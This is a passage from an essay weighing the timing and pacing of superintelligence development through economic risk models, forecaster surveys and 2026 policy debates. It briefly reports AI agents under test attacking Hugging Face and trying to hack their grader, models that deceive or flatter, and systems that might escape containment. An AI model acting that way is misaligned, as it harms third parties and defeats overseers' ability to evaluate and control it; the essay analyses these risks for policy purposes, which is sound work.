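Thorstad also doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to end. One is that humanity will become more united and so take better care of itself. But several countries already have at least 5 percent of the world's people, so uniting with everyone else would raise the stakes for their governments at most twentyfold. Another is that people will settle other planets. That would help against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the danger by managing the other risks. If AI could, and nothing else could, the perilous period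 would last as long as people put off building it.

### Outrunning the danger

Another possibility is that economic growth will end the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world in which the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress means spending less time at each level, which shrinks the area under the hazard curve:

∫ δ dt = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA,

where A is the level of technology. Suppose civilisation has to pass through a stage that carries a danger of 0.2 percent a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent. Going twice as fast cuts it to 5 percent, and going half as fast raises it to 18 percent. People living through the acceleration may see the yearly danger rise and conclude that speed is making things worse, when it is only bringing forward a danger they would have met anyway.

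So far this gives no reason to think that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore let society buy safety, for instance by monitoring for new diseases or banning risky products. If x is the share of its potential output that society consumes, the yearly danger is

δ = cAᵅxᵝ,

where c is a constant and β is larger than α, which is larger than zero. Take α = 1 and β = 2, the values in their simulation. If technology doubles and people spend all the extra output on safety, x falls by half and the danger falls by half too. If they consume all of it instead, the danger doubles.

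A poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, because food and housing matter more to it than a small chance of disaster. A rich society gains less from further consumption and has more to lose, so it buys more safety. The danger therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve after a similar one that some have found in pollution. Whether the danger falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely depends on risk aversion, which also mattered in Jones's calculations. It can do so only if risk aversion is above 1, which means that extra consumption loses its value quickly.

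In the simulation, the danger is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about 25 years and then declines. The chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By my calculation, freezing technology at today's level for ten years would lower it by about the same amount. If safety researchers could use those ten years to reduce the risk from launching superintelligence by even two or three percentage points, the freeze would be worth that loss.

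The danger also declines very slowly. In the long run, society has to become 32 times as productive for the danger to halve, which takes about 170 years at 2 percent growth. Even in this fairly hopeful simulation, the perilous period is much longer than Thorstad's weekend.

### When progress itself is the danger

Some risks come from making new discoveries, as when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. Going faster increases the total risk of this kind only if it makes each experiment more dangerous. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same, because the risk lasts half as long. But if the yearly risk quadruples, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, the total doubles.

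Safety spending can change this, since a society that sees more danger may spend more on preventing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, once such spending is under way, faster progress can lower total risk even when doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly danger. But they admit this works best for measures that cover many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses protects against every laboratory in a city, while each laboratory has to buy its own protective suits.

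Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper that the safest rate of growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business blog 2PM, inferred from this that caution should never mean slowing down. But the paper also says, in a passage the blog quotes, that the safest rate can be finite. If AI pushed growth above that rate, slowing down would make humanity safer. So a person can accept the paper's case against stagnation and still want AI to develop more slowly than it does now.

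The conclusion also fails if safety improves over time regardless of how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the danger is proportional to technology but falls with the square of time, as treaties and safety tools improve. With one choice of numbers, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving if technology stays where it is and a 14 percent chance if it grows slowly. If technology grows fast enough, catastrophe is certain. Defenders of delay usually have something like this in mind, since they want safety work to continue while dangerous technology is on hold.

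The result can also fail if rich societies don't buy the safety they should. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the decline in risk. A participant in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that governments build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The Cold War supports this. The United States and the Soviet Union became much richer after 1950, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

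Thorstad adds that research meant to make people safer can itself be dangerous. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, and large asteroids hit the Earth so rarely that misuse may be the greater risk. He also objected that an early draft of the growth paper blamed the danger on consumption, when most people who worry about extinction fear new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model avoids that criticism. Aschenbrenner's draft already conceded that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

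### How dangerous the present is

All of these arguments depend on an estimate of the danger of staying where we are. There have been too few nuclear wars to calculate the risk from past cases, so researchers ask people to estimate it. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. They asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among specialists and 1 percent among superforecasters. Half of the specialists gave answers between 1 and 18.5 percent.

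The table turns some of these answers into yearly rates and shows what they would add up to if they never changed.

| Estimate | Per year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Median specialist | 0.25% | 2.5% | 12% | 22% |
| Specialist at the upper quartile | 1% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |

The median figures are fairly reassuring for a ten-year delay, but over a century, the median specialist's figure implies a more than one-in-five chance of a nuclear war that kills over 10 million people. Someone who wants to prolong the present because they like it should worry about that, even if humanity would survive.

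Most such wars would not end humanity, so these rates are too high to use as the background hazard in Binder's model. If the chance of extinction from other causes were 0.01 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the best wait in that model would rise from 38 years to about 60.

The numbers are also rough. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave about the same yearly chance, 0.05 percent, to nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, or about 80 times as many people. They were a different group answering a different question, but the two figures still seem hard to reconcile. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months in that tournament without changing each other's views much.

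Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used forecasts from the same tournament to work out the yearly chance that an engineered pandemic kills more than 1 percent of humanity. Superforecasters put it at about 0.04 percent up to 2030 and 0.06 percent from then until 2050, while specialists put it at 0.18 and then 0.35 percent. Both groups expected about 0.05 percent a year after 2050. The time of perils hypothesis predicts this kind of rise and fall, but only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity, and Clancy treats the pattern as weak evidence.

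A survey about smaller disasters shows how quickly background risk can change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but a model had already done it by April 2025. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which uses historical cases as well as expert opinion, estimates that a different advance in AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

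A pause that began now would therefore start from a more dangerous position than one that began in 2020.

### Changes that nobody plans

Even without a catastrophe, the world would not stay as it is. Birth rates have fallen in most countries, and demographers expect the world's population to shrink eventually. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be nearly 30 percent smaller than the one before, and the tenth would be about a twentieth the size of the first. Hanson expects fast-growing groups to reverse the decline eventually. Either way, the effect would be modest over a 38-year delay but could be enormous over two or three centuries.

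Fewer people would mean fewer researchers, and research already seems to be getting harder. Clancy infers this because countries spend more and more on science but get only steady growth. Slower growth matters because, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, if technology improved by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage, the danger would fall too slowly and catastrophe would be certain. AI might make up for the missing researchers, so a delay of a century or more could depend on the AI systems that people still allowed.

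Institutions change faster than populations. Many of the people who gave Williams and colleagues high estimates of nuclear risk mentioned weakening arms control agreements. A long delay would need its own agreement, which governments would have to enforce throughout. The League of Nations existed for 26 years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer, having been in force since 1970, but North Korea left it and built a bomb.

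The climate will also keep changing. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 suggests that warming is unlikely to end humanity, but it could still destroy many of the places and ways of life that people hope to keep. Seas will continue to rise for centuries even if emissions stop. Halting all technological progress would make warming worse, because people would be left with today's batteries and power stations. If only superintelligence were halted, engineers could still improve them, though without the help superintelligence might have given.

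### Slowing only the dangerous part

If most of the danger comes from new technology, slowing that technology should reduce the danger. In biology, Ord's differential progress would mean delaying the most dangerous inventions while speeding up vaccines, early warning and other defences. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down research as a whole. Their main result is about changing the pace of all research at once, so it doesn't count against delaying only superintelligence.

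Slowing all of science looks like a poor alternative. Clancy considers a one-year pause in science that would delay a dangerous era of biotechnology by a year but leave later generations slightly poorer and shorter-lived. In a simple version of the calculation, the pause is worthwhile only if the new dangers would kill more than about 0.2 percent of people a year, and the forecasts imply between 0.002 and 0.04 percent. Including the risk of extinction can change the answer, because the specialists' estimates of that risk are about 140 times the superforecasters'. If the specialists are right and the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare, one version of Clancy's model counts against speeding up science.

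Targeted measures look much better. In a survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The experts put the yearly chance of a major epidemic at 1.25 percent without new safeguards. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies stopped users from bypassing safety rules and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. If those rates lasted ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12 percent without the safeguards and 4 percent with them.

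Governments could also reduce the nuclear danger during a delay. The median specialist thought that a package of six policies, including a secure crisis line between the leaders of all nuclear powers, would halve the danger, cutting the chance over a century from 22 percent to about 12 percent. But the same specialists gave the crisis line only a 15 percent chance of being adopted.

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could slow harmful technology selectively. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Biology gives his view some support, since an AI system that helps fix a failed virology experiment can help someone develop a vaccine or make a weapon, and the advice may be the same in both cases.

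Checking DNA orders partly avoids this problem because it distinguishes between customers rather than techniques. A vaccine laboratory can still buy what it needs, while an unknown buyer who orders parts of a dangerous virus has to explain why. Safeguards on AI are harder to maintain. If a company releases a capable model for anyone to download, users can remove its restrictions, and Clancy thinks governments probably can't prevent such releases.

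Superintelligence may be easier to separate from other technology in one respect, because training the most advanced AI takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide. It is harder to separate in another, because the general abilities that would make a system dangerous would also make it good at medicine and at defending computer networks. A government could permit narrow systems that design drugs and forbid broader ones, but companies would have a strong incentive to make the permitted systems a little more general each year.

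Von Neumann thought that attempts to keep military science separate from other science worked for perhaps five years at a time. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. Five years might be enough to set up worldwide checks on DNA orders, but it is much shorter than the 38-year delay that is optimal in Binder's model when safety work lowers the launch risk by 10 percent a year.

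## Whether a later transition would be safer

Bostrom's and Binder's timing models both assume that the risk of launching superintelligence falls while people wait. Safety research may well lower it, but other conditions will change too. Suppose three companies can build superintelligence today, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14 percent. If a delay cuts each company's risk to 2 percent but lets the number of companies grow to ten, that chance rises to about 18 percent.

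### The case for going ahead soon

Very few organisations can currently build the most advanced AI. Alberto judged in a September 2026 newsletter essay, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Frontier developers also depend on huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can trace. Neither condition is sure to last. Bostrom warns that if chips and methods keep improving during a pause, people might eventually be able to run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and nobody could then govern it.

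Political attention may fade as well. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down. Bostrom points out that people who call for a pause lose credibility if they are ignored and no catastrophe follows. A government may find it easier to supervise the arrival of superintelligence while voters and companies are worried.

Delay would also postpone any protection that better AI could offer. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* gives the example of a universal vaccine against deadly viruses.

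Apart from the point about vaccines, these are better reasons to take control of the transition soon than to complete it soon. Having few developers with data centres that are easy to find makes it easier for governments to supervise a launch, but also to enforce a slowdown. The case for an early launch also requires these conditions to disappear faster than the technology becomes safe. In the example of the three companies, that depends on whether seven more catch up during the delay. They probably will if only the leaders stop, but may not if the limits apply to everyone.

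### The case for waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares propose banning advanced AI, research into better AI algorithms, and the computing infrastructure that advanced AI needs. If they are right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, a delay of a year or two would achieve very little, because the science is nowhere near ready.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but only because today's models can misbehave in ways that researchers can study directly. He believes a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a computer network. Studying them then would have taught researchers little about aligning more capable models.

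Two things in 2026 persuaded Amodei that the industry should slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Then a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers, although this had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

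Competition makes it hard for any company to respond to such warnings alone. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees the company was open to slowing down but feared its competitors would not coordinate.

Governments are not well prepared either. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to act. In four years, AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US federal government opposed states' attempts to regulate the most advanced systems.

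Immature science is a good reason to wait if researchers use the time to advance it. Competition and weak institutions are poorer reasons because time alone fixes neither. Companies competing to build AI in 2027 may compete just as hard in 2032. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments build up their ability to regulate AI without slowing its development in the meantime. That would sacrifice less than a delay, but it works only if governments can build that ability before they need it.

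### The dispute over pacing in 2026

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for pacing. Someone could support developing these tools without thinking it was already time to slow down.

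In September, Amodei went further, proposing that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would have them too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not use a slowdown to overtake the United States.

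Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports, but the US government accepted some of the supervision. Later in September, the White House published an accord that encouraged companies to admit evaluators, and it arranged a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back.

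Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wants to regulate the speed of a race that his company, Anthropic, is winning. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pace. But it doesn't show that the present pace is safe, and a government could impose a slower one on every company, including Anthropic. OpenAI likewise says in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, not any single laboratory, should determine the pace of AI.

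Others thought pacing did too little or was unrealistic. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence in November, after Meta's head of AI warned that superintelligence was arriving, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but doubted that research itself would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

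### Pausing once the capability exists

Musk's suggestion resembles a strategy that Bostrom examines in a more elaborate version of his timing model, which has two phases. During the first, nobody can build superintelligence yet, so safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. The second begins when someone could launch it but holds back. Researchers can then test the actual system in confinement and use its abilities in their own work.

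Bostrom expects safety to improve very rapidly for the first few weeks or months of the second phase, and quickly for about another year. He expects progress to return to roughly its pre-second-phase rate for several years, then become very slow because researchers will have solved the easier problems.

Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent, and safety work cuts it by a tenth in each year before the capability exists, by half in the first year afterwards, and by a tenth in each later year. Adding a year before the capability exists lowers the risk to 45 percent. Pausing for a year afterwards instead lowers it to 25 percent, and a second year of pausing lowers it only to 22.5 percent. If about the same number of people die in each of these years, the first year after the capability arrives is by far the best year to wait.

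In Bostrom's calculations, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. In many cases it is also best to hurry through the first phase to reach the productive period sooner. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Someone who cares mainly about future generations could accept the late pause but reject the hurry, because hurrying is meant to help people who may die before the launch. They would probably also want a longer pause once the capability exists.

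Bostrom also considers what to do if nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. In this scenario, researchers test the system each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, and the probability that it fails equals its remaining risk. A system with an 80 percent risk will usually fail. Systems with risks of 10 and 20 percent will both usually pass, so the test is hardly useful for distinguishing between them. Even this crude test is better than a fixed launch date, because people can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. But Bostrom points out that this requires decision-makers to be willing to act on bad results.

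The two-phase model assumes that the system does no harm until someone launches it. Bostrom allows for the rest of the world becoming more dangerous during the pause, for instance because less advanced AI helps people make biological weapons. In the model, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. But a powerful system might escape while its developers are studying it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face and had not launched them as a product.

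### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan's model includes the danger of continuing to run a powerful system. It covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Running the current system and advancing to a stronger one can each cause a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Safety research reduces both dangers.

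Gan asks whether a government could promise both to cap the monthly hazard rate of catastrophe and to delay each level of AI capability by no more than 12 months. The limit on delay is meant to keep a rival country from overtaking. The 12-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much of China's progress relies on American models and methods.

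The risk ceiling in Gan's main scenario is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without safety research, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the combined ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the companies devote all their computing power to safety, so they need at least 17 months. The period lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, which gives them 30. If safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, they would need more than 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

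Gan proposes that companies spend the first year on safety alone and then develop AI along the original path, a year late. By then, they will have four times as much computing power, so keeping to the original path will take an eighth of it instead of half, and they can use the rest for more safety research. The table compares this plan with developing AI at full speed and with a cheaper version of the plan. The second column gives the productivity of safety research as a share of its level in the main scenario.

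| Policy | Productivity | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | none |
| A year of safety work first | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| A year of safety work first | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Seven and a half months of safety work first | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

The plan would cut the risk from 75 to 8 percent and reduce the value that customers receive over five years by only 13 percent. But customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months, and the companies would have to survive that long without their income.

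These figures are guesses or assumptions. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent risk and the 18 months only "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. It also guessed that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model's results therefore depend on the assumption that safety research works fairly well, and are not evidence for it.

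The results depend heavily on the assumed productivity. Suppose a company slows development just enough to stay below the ceiling. At half the assumed productivity, it would finish about two years late, and at a quarter, more than four years late. A rival that needed one year to catch up would overtake it in either case.

### Early or late

Gan finds that the early months of a pause are usually worth more than later ones, which seems to contradict Bostrom. In the main scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and starting the pause later never lowers it further. Knowledge gained early protects people from every later model. By the end of the full-speed path, the models are too dangerous to keep running while researchers study them. Keeping the final model running for one month would carry a risk of about 45 percent.

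Pausing later can be better if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. In one version, productivity triples over the period and half of what people learn at the start is useless by the end. The best time to pause is then after about nine months, but this reduces the risk only slightly, to 27 percent compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately.

The models disagree partly because they start at different points. Gan's early pause happens after AI has taken over all software engineering, which would have seemed very late to anyone calling for a pause in 2023. It matters more whether developers can safely hold a superintelligence while they study it. If they can, they should pause once they have one, because they will learn most from the real system. Otherwise, they should pause at the last system they can control.

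The AI Futures Project agrees with Bostrom that extra time is more valuable late in AI development, when smarter AI can help with the research. But it would begin a sharp slowdown at about the point where AI automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. People who plan to wait for a later moment may miss it, because governments change their minds and developers may pass that moment before anyone agrees that it has arrived. A moderate slowdown now would also give officials some practice.

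### How much safety research achieves

AI agents could make safety research more productive. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable faults in small models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If this works for larger models too, extra time may now improve safety much more than it did when people had to do all the research themselves.

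But in those experiments, the agents could measure whether they had succeeded. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, and none did clearly better than guessing. AI can therefore speed up work on faults that people already know how to measure, but it is a poor judge of which research is worth doing.

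In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

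If today's models are safe because their abilities are limited, that protection will disappear as they improve. This supports waiting, but it is also a problem for a monthly ceiling on risk, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit of 1 or 2 percent if the available methods might miss a much larger danger. The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside assessors estimate each company's risk, but accepts that the estimates would be subjective and that companies would press for low ones. Limits on how companies use their computing power would be easier to check, though Gan shows that the risk under such limits could be far higher or lower than expected.

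Better measurement would reduce the losses from any of these policies. In Gan's scenario, a government that has to allow for productivity as low as 69 percent of the assumed level must accept a 13 percent loss to customers. If it could rule out productivity below the assumed level, it could keep both promises with a loss of 4.1 percent. Part of any extra time would therefore be well spent on finding out how well safety research works.

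### How a pause can go wrong

A real pause might not make the transition safer, even if a perfect one would. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a pause that comes too early may persuade people that pausing is pointless, so they refuse to pause later, when it would help. If Amodei is right about 2023, a pause then would have carried this risk.

An overhang is unused computing power or methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. The jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, and people would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. Gan finds that catching up quickly can also reduce risk, because companies spend less time at each dangerous level. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if researchers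 learn nothing from it. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk.

That result assumes that advancing to a stronger model is no more dangerous when it happens quickly, which people who worry about an overhang would deny. A better reply is that governments could lift the limits gradually, first letting companies resume with a fraction of their computing power, as Gan's plan does. This is harder if a long international agreement collapses, because nobody could then set new limits. The AI Futures Project fears that in that case the stored computing power could lead to very rapid progress.

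A pause may also drive work into secret projects or less cooperative countries. One response is to restrict access to advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring countries without certified regulation of advanced AI from importing them. An international agency would certify each country's regulation, much as inspectors monitor nuclear materials. This could work well against a new project that needs a large data centre, but it would do less to limit the use of chips that a country already has or can make, or the development of better algorithms, which requires little equipment.

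Inspectors who can see the computers may still be unable to tell what the work is for, since research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the results of their safety research, along with most of the code. A company that secretly used its allowance for safety research to improve its products would then be giving those improvements to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

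If a government stops private companies from developing AI but exempts its armed forces, development may become more secretive and more focused on weapons, and the exemption could help a small group seize power. Bostrom thinks an international ban on all new frontier systems, with no military exemption, might avoid these problems if countries could verify compliance. He also thinks such a ban would be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

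Bostrom suggests that a pause could become permanent even without procrastination like the swimmer's, because the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait a few more decades. By the end of those decades, others in the same position would have replaced them. An expiry date would help prevent this, as would stating in advance what evidence would end the pause. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that even a permanent ban is much better than extinction, which is true if they are right about the danger.

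A pause is least likely to become permanent if the leading company uses up its lead on extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom put that lead at a few months at most, so the pause could provide little more than the short burst of research at the start of his second phase.

Enforcing a long global ban might require so much surveillance that it pushes the world towards totalitarian rule. The danger depends on what inspectors have to watch. Bostrom describes a modest agreement in which the United States and China temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. This would intrude very little on ordinary people. But if superintelligence could run on a home computer, enforcing a ban would mean watching everyone who owned one. A short pause is therefore safer in this respect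 as well.

### When countries would choose to stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether countries can agree to pause depends on how bad each thinks a catastrophe would be. It is responding to the common view that agreement is impossible because each country would gain by racing while the other stopped. The paper models two countries that each choose between racing and pausing, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

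A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose the countries are equally strong, and that winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause and then proceed safely, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses will win unless there is a catastrophe, which would cost it C. Racing is then worth

0.85 − 0.15C.

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2.3. A country that thinks catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good should therefore pause if the other does too. If the other country races, pausing doesn't remove the danger and lets the other country win, so racing is the better response. Both countries would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither wants to be the only one to stop. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust.

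The threshold falls if losing is less bad. If the loser still gets 0.3, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits, C only has to exceed about 1.3. A higher risk also lowers the threshold. If racing carried a 50 percent risk and the loser got nothing, any C above zero would make a joint pause stable.

In the full model, racing is most tempting when the countries are almost level. If one is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down even while China kept racing, because it could speed up again if China came close. That would give at most about a year of extra time, whereas an agreement might give several years or even decades.

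Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing eliminates the risk, which makes it look better than it would be. If superintelligence remained dangerous after the pause, both countries would face that danger later. They admit that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but argue that concern about AI is growing. They cite the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and polls showing public worry about extinction. But the model depends on what governments believe, and in September 2026 the American president still talked about winning.

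The hotline between the United States and China is a small step towards the trust that a joint pause would need. Each government would also have to be able to check that the other had paused, which will be harder if training ever becomes possible without large data centres.
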